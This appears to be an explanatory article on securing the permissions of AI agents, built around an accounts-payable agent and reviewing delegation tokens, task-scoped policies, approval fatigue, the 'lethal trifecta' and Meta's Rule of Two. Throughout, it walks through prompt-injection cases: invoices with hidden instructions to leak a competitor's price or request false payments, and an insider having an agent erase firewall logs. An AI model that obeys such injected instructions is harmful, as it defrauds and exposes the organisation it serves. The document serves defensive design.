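| The agent uses its own identity | A: 6 permissions | The clerk can have the agent create bills and request payments |
| The agent uses the clerk's login | U: 3 permissions | The agent can open payroll, which is unlisted |
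| The clerk delegates authority to the agent | A ∩ U: 1 permission | The agent can read the ledger |

The intersection A ∩ U contains only what both the agent and the clerk may do. Here that is (ledger, read), which is enough to answer the question. A badly designed system might instead allow a request if either of them has permission. Together they would then have eight permissions, more than either has alone.

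If the agent uses the clerk's login, the logs record everything under the clerk's name. If a bill then goes missing, an auditor can't tell whether the clerk or the agent was responsible. OpenAI recommends giving agents identities distinct from those of employees. But if an agent has its own identity and the logs don't record the user, an auditor can see what the agent did but not who asked for it.

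Delegation needs a token that identifies both the agent and the user. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OAuth token that identifies the agent in "client_id" and the user in "sub", and requires the resource server to use both when deciding whether to allow a request. It doesn't prescribe limiting access to what both the agent and the user are permitted to do, so the ledger's owner still has to write that rule. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains that both limits matter because a user may ask for something company policy prohibits, and a company may give an agent tools that a particular user isn't entitled to use.

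The same calculation applies to individual records. If the agent may read bills from the past 24 months, and the clerk may read the payroll-software firm's bills from any year, the agent should return only that firm's bills from the past 24 months.

When an invoice arrives at three in the morning, the agent isn't acting for a user, so it has to act on its own authority. Kasselman and colleagues describe a separate way for an agent to obtain a token in this case. The company should keep this case apart from those where the agent acts for a user, so that an employee can't choose the version of the agent with six permissions.

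The intersection can also be too strict. The purchasing manager may reasonably want to know whether the company has paid for the chairs, but the intersection doesn't allow this because the manager has no access to the ledger. The company would do better to offer a tool that takes a purchase-order number and returns "paid" or "unpaid" than to give the manager read access to the whole ledger. The tool would reflect a decision by the ledger's owner that people without ledger access may learn this one fact.

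### The confused deputy

An agent that uses its own broad permissions for anyone who asks is an example of the confused deputy, a problem Norm Hardy described in 1988. Hardy's deputy was a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The operating system let the compiler write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

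The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, and the operating system didn't check which one applied to each write. Hardy's solution was to make the user pass the compiler a capability, which both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to pass.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a modern equivalent, in which an organization gives a security-patching agent broad permission to write files on the company's devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence the insider couldn't have deleted directly. Limiting the agent to permissions it shares with the requester would have protected the logs, but it would also have stopped the agent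 from installing patches for ordinary employees. Narrowing the agent's own permissions works better here, since installing patches doesn't require deleting logs. The agencies separately recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs at all.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which outside content borrows the authority of the person the agent works for. A fraudster who emails an invoice has no permissions in the company, so the intersection of the fraudster's permissions and the agent's would be empty. But the agent processes the mailbox under its own identity, and no software treats the email's author as the person making the request, so the fraudster can try to use all six of the agent's permissions. Delegation limits the attack but doesn't prevent it, because if an employee asks the agent to read the same email, the fraudster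 can still try to use the permissions that the agent and that employee share.

### Agents that answer to a group

An agent can disclose information to the wrong people even if it correctly checks the permissions of the person asking. Suppose an agent is in a chat channel with 30 employees. The head of accounts payable asks how much the company owes a supplier, and the agent checks that both it and the head of accounts payable may read the ledger. It then posts the answer in the channel, where the other 29 employees, including the purchasing manager, can read it.

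For a shared answer, the relevant set is the intersection of the agent's permissions with those of everybody who will see it. If U₁ to U₃₀ are the employees' permissions, the agent may draw on a source only if permission to read it is in:

- A ∩ U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ U₃₀

The purchasing manager can't read the ledger, so the ledger isn't in this set. In a large channel, the set may contain almost nothing, and an agent that follows the rule would seem useless. Replying privately to the head of accounts payable is often more practical.

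An answer that was suitable for everyone in a channel in June may also reach a contractor who joins in September and scrolls back. The agent's memory creates a similar problem. If the agent stores a summary of a disputed bill while working for one employee and later uses it to answer another, the ledger's access controls don't check the second employee's permission. The company can keep a separate memory for each user, or label each stored item with its source and check the new reader's permission before the agent uses it.

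### Sub-agents

An agent can pass part of its work to another agent, called a sub-agent. The accounts-payable agent might have a sub-agent extract the figures from a 90-page invoice. This sub-agent needs access to only one message in the mailbox. If it receives a copy of the parent's token, it has all six permissions, and it is also the agent most exposed to whatever the supplier has written.

RFC 8693, a 2020 standard for token exchange, lets the parent agent trade its token for a new one. The parent submits its token to the authorization server, specifies the access requested, and can include a token that identifies the sub-agent. The new token can record that the sub-agent is acting for someone else and list any earlier delegates. The standard contrasts this with impersonation, in which the recipient of the request can't distinguish the delegate from the party it acts for.

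Permissions should shrink or stay the same with each step. With E₀ as the parent's permissions, and E₁ and E₂ as those of the next two agents in the chain:

- E₀ ⊇ E₁ ⊇ E₂

RFC 8693 doesn't guarantee that a new token grants no more access than the parent has. The authorization server decides what to put in the token, so the company has to configure it to refuse requests for more. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prohibiting unapproved delegation unless it has an explicit expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

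A narrow token doesn't make the sub-agent's output safe. The sub-agent can't alter the ledger, but its summary may repeat an instruction injected into the long invoice. The parent, which can write to the ledger, then reads that summary. The agencies warn that if one agent fully trusts another, compromising the second can affect the first.

Kasselman and colleagues consider it bad practice for a tool to forward the token it received when it calls another service. In one of their examples, an attacker finds a token in a log file and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. They recommend that the tool exchange the token it received for a transaction token, which is short-lived and tied to the details of one transaction. A transaction token issued for a €10,800 payment could not be used for any other amount.

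### The state of the standards

The advice from Kasselman and colleagues is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The group, drawn from six identity, security, cloud and AI companies, applies existing identity standards to agents instead of proposing a new protocol. They treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software, and give it a unique identifier and short-lived credentials cryptographically tied to it. They call static API keys an antipattern because the keys don't establish who is using them, and they forbid giving the model access to any credentials. They also say that clicking "approve" in an agent's own window isn't sufficient authorization, and that the authorization server has to issue a grant that other systems can verify.

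IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written from inside the project for an association of identity professionals, says the field has an "assembly gap", not a standards gap. This is largely true of tokens, since OAuth and token exchange are widely used, but less true of identifiers. A June 2026 listing of the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* working group shows that the documents on identifiers and credentials were still drafts. By September the group had adopted the agent draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a successor, according to the draft's status page. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on a document, which may still change a great deal before it becomes a standard, if it ever does.

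*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual draft from an Anthropic employee, adapts the same framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. Every agent gets an identifier that the platform never reassigns. Otherwise, a new agent could receive a retired agent's identifier and inherit any access that nobody had removed.

Kasselman and colleagues leave each organization to decide how to translate a task described in ordinary language into the permissions it needs, and what format to use for its policy. They advise against standardizing the policy format at all because it depends so much on local circumstances. A company can expect tokens to become more standard, but it will probably still have to write its list of systems in its own format and convert it for each product.

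The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published an analysis of responses to a request for information on agent security. OpenAI lists both among the frameworks and protocols relevant to agents, many of which are still being extended to cover agents.

Companies can keep a registry of agents before this work is finished. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys or certificate, and that the registry connect each identity to an authorized role. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. If a contractor copies the accounts-payable agent's software and runs it with an unregistered key, the copy gets no access.

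Someone who steals a registered key would still pass this check. The agencies warn especially about long-lived keys and keys shared by several agents. They recommend a fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call, so that an intercepted message is of little use later. They also want the agent to prove that it is running the expected code. This would detect a tampered copy of the accounts-payable agent, but not a genuine one that has just read a fraudulent invoice.

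## Narrowing permissions to a single task

An agent that has just read a fraudulent invoice can misuse every permission it has at that moment. The accounts-payable agent always has six, because its access scope is a standing one: it is in force around the clock and has to cover every task the agent may get. No single task needs all six:

| Task | Mailbox: read | Purchase orders: read | Ledger: read | Ledger: create | Ledger: append | Queue: write |
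|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to its order | yes | yes | | | | |
| Record the bill | | | yes | yes | | |
| Correct a recorded bill | | | yes | | yes | |
| Request payment | | | yes | | | yes |

The standing scope consists of every permission that at least one of the four tasks needs. During any one task, the agent therefore has four permissions it doesn't need.

The agent doesn't need write access to the payment-request queue while it matches an invoice, but that is when the supplier's text first enters its context window. If it processes 200 invoices a day and needs write access for ten seconds on each, it needs that access for about 33 minutes a day but has it for all 24 hours.

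Giving the agent write access only for those 33 minutes would stop an injected instruction that takes effect immediately, but not one that takes effect at the payment step, because the injected text stays in the context until the agent gets there. The company therefore also has to limit which payment the agent can request.

### Five levels of narrowing

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which least privilege can apply to an agent. For the 180 chairs on the purchase order, at €60 each, they might look like this:

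| Level | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The tools the model can choose from | No payment tool during matching |
| Individual calls | Whether the current step needs the tool | A payment request only after a successful match |
| Arguments | The object, recipient or amount in a call | This order number and at most €10,800 |
| Returned data | How much of a result reaches the model | The order's quantity and price, but no other orders |
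| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | One message to read and nothing to write |

A limit on a task can be lost when one agent delegates to another. In an example from the same review, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, which is a read-only task. One message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit, and the sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can verify who called it, but it can't detect that an email prompted the call.

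### Hiding tools until a step needs them

AgenTRIM, one of the systems that Surapani and colleagues review, works mainly on the first two levels. Before the agent starts, AgenTRIM reconstructs each tool's interface from its code and records of its use, because the tool's own description may be wrong. While the agent works, AgenTRIM filters the tools available at each step and checks calls against the task's current status. Its developers evaluated it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents banking, travel, messaging and office tasks and plants an attacker's instructions in their tools' output.

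Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a stricter method called risk-aware causal gating. People first write a contract for each tool that records what it needs, what it produces and whether its risk is low, medium or high. For a tool of medium or high risk, the contract also lists facts that a trusted source must establish before the model may see the tool. For the payment tool, one such fact could be "order matched". At each step, ordinary software does the following:

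1. It searches for the best sequence of tools from the current state to the goal, with a penalty for risk.
2. It takes the tools for the next step and removes any whose required facts are missing.
3. If no tools remain, it offers the lowest-risk tool that can establish a missing fact, such as one that compares the invoice with the order.
4. If no trusted tool can establish the fact, it withholds the risky tool and asks for outside help.

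A sequence's score is its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, and the sequence with the lowest score is selected. Low risk counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 4, and the company chooses λ.

Suppose a different bookkeeping agent is allowed to delete bills and has to deal with a duplicate. Deleting it takes one high-risk step and scores 1 + 4λ. Looking up both bills and appending a reversing entry takes two low-risk steps and one medium-risk step, and scores 3 + λ. At λ = 2 the scores are 9 and 5, so the software chooses the reversing entry. At λ = 0.5 they are 3 and 3.5, so it chooses deletion. If the deletion then needs an approval that no tool can obtain, the agent gets stuck, even though the reversing entry was available and safer.

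Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on RiskGate, a benchmark they built with 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. For the attacks, they used the 80 tasks in which a high-risk tool looks useful before anyone has authorized it. They ran seven models: Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (all since superseded by newer versions), OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and three of Amazon's Nova models. The injected instruction led to a high-risk call in 25% of trials with a filter that ignored risk, and in none with gating. Under both methods, the models completed every task that required a high-risk tool. Gating used an average of 2,456 tokens per task, about 17% more than the other filter's 2,101.

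All seven models scored exactly 25% and exactly 0%, which reflects the benchmark's design more than the models' behavior. A quarter of the 80 tasks contain a dangerous shortcut that the simpler filter reveals, and no model can call a tool that the surrounding software has removed. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works when the contracts are right, but it doesn't measure how often a company would get them right. The results also depend on the setting of λ. At 0.5, half the tasks that needed an authorized high-risk tool failed.

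Gating also fails if an attacker can forge the facts that make a tool available. In accounts payable, "order matched" would have to come from software that compares the two records, not from a line in the invoice. Gating does not limit the payment amount once the payment tool is visible.

### Finding the smallest set of permissions

MiniScope works from the agent's whole plan instead of one step at a time. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes it as computing a minimal set of permissions for a plan and asking the user to approve that set.

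This takes some computation because several permissions may allow the same operation. Google's documentation lists the OAuth scopes for every method of 517 programming interfaces, and where a method has several, any one of them is enough. Choosing among them is an integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. In its simplest form, xₚ is 1 if the set includes permission p and 0 if it doesn't, and cₚ is the cost assigned to that permission:

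- minimize the sum of cₚxₚ
- subject to: for every call in the plan, the set includes at least one permission that allows it

MiniScope solves a problem of this kind, using the fact that some OAuth scopes contain others. However, there may be no single smallest set of permissions, because two permissions can each be enough for a task while neither covers everything the other does. Microsoft assigns a privilege level to almost every permission in Graph, its interface to Microsoft 365 data, but two permissions like these can have the same level.

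An agent that needs a supplier's address could find it in either the ledger or the purchase-order database. Reading the ledger would also expose the payment history, while reading the database would expose negotiated prices. Least privilege rules out granting access to both but doesn't determine which one to grant. That depends on how sensitive each permission is rated, so whoever sets the ratings decides which information matters more to protect. A user who sees only the chosen permission may not realize there was an alternative.

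### Policies that change during the task

Progent, a system that Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe in *Progent*, limits the inputs of calls as well as the choice of tools. Its policies consist of rules such as "allow a payment request if the order number is that of the chairs and the amount is at most €10,800". It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first policy. No outside text has entered the context yet.
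2. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the policy. The policy follows default deny, and prohibitions take precedence.
3. After a refusal, the agent normally gets a message that gives the reason and repeats the user's task, so that it can try another way. Progent can also stop the agent or ask the user.
4. After a call, the policy model decides whether the policy may need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the result of the call, which an attacker may have written. Only if it decides yes does it read the result and propose a new policy.
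5. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, compares the two policies. A narrower policy takes effect immediately, while a broader one needs approval.

The new policy P′ takes effect without approval only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows. For example, if P′ raises the maximum payment to €18,000, the solver can find a call for €12,000 that P′ allows and P doesn't, so the change needs approval. A proposal that removes one permission and adds another also needs approval, even if the total stays the same.

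Christodorescu and colleagues believe that policy languages that support this kind of formal reasoning are the key to changing an agent's permissions while untrusted text is in its context. The solver's answer doesn't depend on whether an injected instruction led the model to propose the change.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The test setting was deliberately unfavourable, because software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. The first policy, with no later changes, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

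GPT-4o is long superseded, and injections succeed less often against stronger models even without Progent. Against Claude Sonnet 4, itself since replaced, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. The reduction in percentage points is smaller than for GPT-4o, but Progent still stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Two choices in the AgentDojo test probably helped Progent's results. The researchers left non-sensitive read-only tools open to every task, so the test provides little evidence about narrowing what an agent reads. They also excluded two attacks that persuade the agent to book a different but legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the task's permissions. In accounts payable, for example, it wouldn't stop a false invoice that cites a real order and lists the correct amount.

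### Tying a payment to its source

To set a maximum amount in a rule, someone has to know the amount in advance. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of a bank balance. The right figure depends on what the bank reports, so nobody can write it into a permission beforehand. A general spending cap doesn't solve the problem, because a $500 limit doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499 when the user asked for $100.

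In their system, PAuth, the user's request itself is the authorization, and each server checks its own part. Suppose an employee asks the agent to request payment for the chairs at the quantity and price on the order:

1. The user reviews the task and submits it to the servers that will take part.
2. Each server uses a language model to translate the task into code and derive the call it should expect. The queue expects a payment to the order's supplier of quantity × unit price.
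3. The purchase-order database returns 180 and €60 in signed envelopes that record where each value came from. The agent can pass the envelopes on but can't alter them.
4. The queue checks the call against what it expects and accepts €10,800. If the agent requests €12,000 because the invoice bills for 200 chairs, the queue asks the user.

Sharma and colleagues evaluated PAuth on AuthBench, which they built on AgentDojo. PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, which altered values, substituted tools or skipped a condition. Ordinary OAuth permissions allowed every call with altered values. In a separate check on the AgentDojo cases, four models translated the tasks without causing any wrong refusals or approvals.

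Perfect scores on tests of this size don't rule out errors. If the cases were a random sample of real ones, zero errors in 100 tasks would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-refusal rate at nearly 3%. For the 634 calls, the limit would be about 0.5%. The cases weren't a random sample, so the real rates could be higher.

The larger drawback is that PAuth requires every server to run a language model and support the signed envelopes. It also relies on each server to report accurate data, so a false price in the purchase-order database would produce a validly signed payment for the wrong amount.

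*ToolFence* (2026) describes another way to connect values to their sources. An isolated model that sees only the user's task and the tool descriptions drafts the permissions before the agent starts. For each tool input, the draft either fixes the value before execution, requires it to come from a particular field of an earlier call's result, or leaves it to the agent because it doesn't affect authority. For the chairs, the amount would have to come from the purchase order, but the agent could write the accompanying note freely. The draft also limits how often the agent may make a call, so one task can't produce ten payments.

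### When the request doesn't determine the permissions

Suppose an employee tells the agent to "deal with the chair supplier's invoice". A policy that allows only recording the bill is too narrow if the employee also wanted it paid, but one that allows payment is too broad if the employee wanted to dispute the extra 20 chairs first. If the system waits to read the invoice before setting the policy, so that the task is clearer, a fraudster who wrote the invoice can influence the policy.

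An example from Shi and colleagues shows why better wording can't always solve this. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the agent legitimately needs permissions that the user never mentioned. But one of those recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The legitimate and malicious requests for more access both arrive as text in an email.

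Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the task is clear. This is reasonable, because even a clear instruction to pay Bob $100 gets an overly broad permission under OAuth. They suggest that the agent could restate an unclear task and let the user confirm it, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary. But a company has to deal with both ambiguity and overly broad permissions before it can rely on task-level permissions. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt could be used to request broader access from PAuth than the user intended.

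Either an administrator or a model can write the policy for a task. An administrator can write it in advance, test it and have a colleague review it. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent's reliance on manual policies as error-prone, and warns that malicious tool results could lead its update mechanism to relax the rules. Progent's solver partly addresses the second problem by identifying every update that would expand permissions, but someone still has to reject the bad ones.

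On Agent Security Bench, policies with hand-written rules reduced attack success to 0%, compared with 3.9% for policies that a model wrote alone. Most of the model's failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate tools. The comparison favors the hand-written rules because the people who wrote them could use their knowledge of which tools to trust. An administrator facing an unfamiliar tool might make the same mistake as the model.

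An administrator can write the standing access scope S, and a model can write a policy P for the task. If the software allows only the access that both permit (S ∩ P), a mistake in P can block legitimate work or leave the agent with unnecessary access, but it can't give the agent access outside S.

The accounts-payable agent may not need a model to write its policies. Its tasks repeat, so an administrator can write four templates, one for each row of the task table, and ordinary software can fill in the order number and amount. The templates also cover invoices that the agent processes without a user's request. Templates are harder to write for open-ended work, such as the finance director's investigation of late payments.

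### Temporary elevation

Temporary elevation starts from a small baseline and adds a permission for one task. The accounts-payable agent could have read access to the mailbox, the purchase orders and the ledger as its baseline. To request payment for the chairs, it would go through four steps:

1. **Request.** The agent asks to write one payment request and gives the order number and amount.
2. **Approval.** Software checks that the order matches. It approves amounts below €10,000 itself and sends the €10,800 request to a person.
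3. **Use.** The agent receives a token for this payment alone, valid for five minutes.
4. **Return to the baseline.** The token stops working after one use or after five minutes, whichever comes first.

The limit of one use matters as much as the time limit. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can remain valid after its task is complete, or expire halfway through and force the agent to request another. If the token lasted an hour and the payment took one minute, the agent would keep write access for 59 minutes after making the payment. They also propose requiring fresh authorization before an agent writes if it has read untrusted content. The accounts-payable agent would need this authorization for every invoice.

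Existing services can partly narrow permissions to a single task. GitHub can issue a token that covers only named repositories and permissions and expires after an hour, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. A five-minute limit would require a way to revoke the token early or an intermediary that stops accepting it.

### Putting a price on permissions

An expiry time gives the agent no reason to request less access. The same October 2026 paper proposes showing a price to the planner, the part of an agent that chooses its next action. Baseline permissions are free. Extra permissions, up to a limit set by the owner, cost units per minute from a budget that refills over time. The organization's security team also forbids some combinations of permissions regardless of budget.

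The price rate is s × Σ(h × w), summed over the extra permissions the agent has at that moment:

- w is the power of the permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering
- h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests
- s starts at 1 and rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination

More powerful permissions also have shorter leases. In the paper's example, a lease can last at most 60/w minutes, which is 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

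In the example, a coding agent has to repair a failing build. It sees that reading the code would cost 1.5 units a minute, while reading and writing would cost 12. Write access doubles s from 1.5 to 3, which also raises the cost of the read permission, so the combined rate is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault. It then adds write access, which brings the combined rate to 14 units a minute because it has asked twice, and releases both permissions after another six minutes. The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240.

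The planner sees how much of the budget each tool would use and how much its unused permissions are taking up. It can give permissions back early, and a refusal comes with a reason and any alternative that would use less of the budget. A separate component that issues credentials enforces the budget, so the limit applies even if the planner ignores these figures.

In the example, capacity is 600 units and refill is 5 a minute, so an agent can spend at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units in an hour unless the owner grants more. That allows at most 300 minutes of write permission in total across all systems, and fewer if h or s is above 1. The cap limits the agent's exposure but not the damage, since an attacker can copy a secret in seconds. An attacker could also block the agent's real work by making it spend its budget on useless requests.

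The example comes from a short simulation with invented settings, and nobody has established that planners respond to such prices. A model might ignore them, or save units by leaving the task unfinished. The paper proposes comparing four groups of agents: one with no signal, one with an instruction to prefer low privilege, one with visible prices, and one with prices and an enforced budget. If visible prices alone changed behaviour, companies could adopt them fairly cheaply. Otherwise, most of the value would come from the enforced budget, which works even if the planner ignores the prices.

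### Approval fatigue and false refusals

All of these systems sometimes have to ask a person for permission, and people who receive many requests stop reading them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. But a person who has just approved many requests in a row is poorly prepared to notice one that is different.

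The number of questions depends heavily on what triggers them. The accounts-payable agent makes at least 800 tool calls a day. If a person took 15 seconds to confirm each one, confirming them all would take at least 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, and the company might as well have that person process the invoices. If only payments of €10,000 or more needed approval, and one invoice in 20 was that large, the person would get ten questions a day and have time to check each invoice against its order.

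On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy changes were expansions that needed approval. Attack success fell to 0% when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just any recipient and would reject a malicious address. A tired employee would presumably do worse. Approving every expansion automatically already reduced attack success to 1.0%, so even a perfect reviewer could lower it by only one more percentage point.

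PAuth reduces the questions a user must answer by checking intermediate values itself. Of its 100 legitimate test tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. To get the same protection by hand, a user would have to approve each of those calls, including calls containing figures the user had never seen.

Surapani and colleagues recommend that the permission question show the operation, its inputs, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The person should also be able to approve the operation once, narrow it or change its inputs. The explanation should come from the system that issues permissions, because an injected instruction may have shaped the agent's own account. Combining related requests can make an attack easier to recognize, since each request might look harmless on its own. In the elastic proposal's simulated attack, the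 owner gets one question about access to 22 private repositories during a task that was supposed to summarize public issues.

Narrowing permissions can also cause false refusals, and filters that look only at tools are prone to them. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a filter that has a model choose the necessary tools before the task starts. With the filter, the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks and more attacks succeeded than with Progent, because the filter could only block a tool completely or allow every use of it.

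For payments, a company can tolerate quite a few false refusals. If each one costs €5 in staff time and a fraudulent payment costs €9,900, a control pays for itself as long as it causes fewer than 1,980 false refusals for each fraud it prevents. This estimate leaves out delays to suppliers and any pressure to restore the agent's standing access.

Surapani and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate these systems. They want evaluations to report false refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented. Without such figures, a company can test the narrower permissions alongside the standing scope for a few weeks, logging each action that would have been refused but letting it proceed, and have the ledger's owner judge each case. The trial would show how much legitimate work the new limits would have interrupted, but it would add no protection while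 it ran.

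## How permitted sources become dangerous in combination

Suppose the chair supplier wants to know what the company pays a competitor. It sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to look up the competitor's latest order and copy the price into the payment request. The accounts-payable agent can disclose the price without leaving its access scope:

1. It reads the invoice, which the mailbox entry allows.
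2. It reads the competitor's order, which the purchase-order entry allows.
3. It adds a payment request with the price in the description, which the queue entry allows.
4. The queue sends the supplier its usual notice, including the description.

Whoever approved the entries probably considered them one at a time, and nobody decided whether the agent should be able to both read purchase orders and notify suppliers. Reading the orders seems harmless if the agent can't tell outsiders about them, as does notifying suppliers if the agent knows nothing confidential.

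Limiting the agent to the order the invoice cites would stop this version of the attack at the second step. But the supplier's own order may also contain something worth stealing, such as a buyer's note that the company would have paid €70 a chair.

### Counting the routes

An agent that can read r systems and write to w systems has up to r × w routes from a source to a destination. The accounts-payable agent reads three systems and writes to two, so it has 3 × 2 = 6 routes. One of them starts and ends in the ledger, and the other five cross between systems:

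| Source | To the ledger | To the payment-request queue |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice mailbox | Bills, including false ones | Payment requests, including false ones |
| Purchase-order database | Negotiated prices, which the payroll clerk could then read | Negotiated prices, which a supplier could then read |
| Accounting ledger | Same system | Payment history, which a supplier could then read |

One more readable system adds two routes, one to each destination. A system that the agent can both read and write adds r + w + 1 routes, where r and w are the numbers of systems it can already read and write. Here that is six routes. Web search is such a system, so approving it would double the total to 12. An agent that can read ten systems and write to ten others has 100 routes, though a reviewer has only 20 permissions to check.

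To steal data through an injected instruction, an attacker needs the agent to have access to a source that outsiders can write to, a source with confidential data and a destination that outsiders can see. If the agent has u, p and e of these respectively, there are u × p × e combinations to review. The count doesn't measure how dangerous they are, since the agent's job can require combining sources, as when it records bills from the mailbox.

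For the accounts-payable agent, u is 1 (the mailbox) and e is 1 (the queue). All three sources contain confidential data, because the mailbox also holds other suppliers' invoices, so there are 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 combinations. Web search would raise both u and e to 2, giving 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. Reducing any of the three numbers to zero would eliminate all the combinations.

### The lethal trifecta

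Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", also gave this combination its best-known name. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can get in front of the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

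A model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, so it can't reliably distinguish instructions by their source, which makes prompt injection possible. An attacker who can supply some of that input can tell the agent to fetch private data and send it out.

The accounts-payable agent has all three capabilities, since the queue's notice goes to the supplier. Willison considers the ways an agent can leak data almost limitless, because it can do so by loading an image or showing the user a link to click.

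Keeping all three capabilities is risky even with a filter that blocks most attacks. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. If a fraudster sends 50 different malicious invoices through such a filter, the chance that at least one gets past it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, assuming the attempts are independent.

Published results for defences against prompt injection also appear too optimistic. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its own rules). For most of these defences, researchers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than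 90% of the time against most of them, and human participants in a contest with a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12. The study dates from October 2025, and newer models may resist more of these attacks, but it is a good reason to distrust any defence tested only against a fixed list of attacks.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data, as Willison acknowledges. A fraudster who gets the agent to record a false bill and request payment doesn't need any private data. The trifecta also leaves out accidental disclosure, which requires no attacker. For example, the agent might explain a disputed price to the supplier by quoting what the company pays another supplier.

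### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similar rule for programmers working on the Chrome browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

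"Change state" is the important addition because it covers false bills and deleted records as well as stolen data. An agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't operate autonomously. It needs a person to approve its actions or another reliable check.

The accounts-payable agent has all three properties, and none is easy to remove:

- Without A, it would accept invoices only from trusted senders. The attacker in the chair example is a supplier the company already trusts.
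- Without B, it couldn't open the purchase orders and would have nothing to compare the invoices with.
- Without C, it could only draft bills and payment requests for a person to approve. At 15 seconds each, 200 payment requests would take 50 minutes a day, and the person would have to notice a competitor's price in the description.

Meta also allows another reliable check, which is more useful here. The queue could generate the notice from a template that contains only the order number, the amount and the date. It could also reject any amount that doesn't match the order, since an agent could otherwise hide a price in the cents. These changes would stop the agent from sending data out through the notice, and no entry would have to be removed from the access scope. The agent could still record a false bill.

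An agent may also change its combination of properties during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with access to the internet but not to private data. When it opens internal systems, it keeps the untrusted text in its context but permanently loses the ability to send anything out.

Meta's diagram of the rule originally marked the combination of A and C as safe. Willison, who had praised the rule, later objected that an agent with this combination can do harm even without private data. One of the rule's authors accepted the criticism, relabelled the diagram and described the rule as a minimum requirement that is not sufficient for security. Part of the disagreement depends on what counts as a sensitive system. If the payment-request queue counts, an agent with access to only the mailbox and the queue has all three properties. An agent that reads email and edits a public web page has only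 two, but an attacker could still use it to deface the page.

The limit applies to each session separately, which leaves another gap. A new session begins with an empty context window, but if the agent copied an injected instruction into a ledger note during an earlier session, the instruction would still be in the note.

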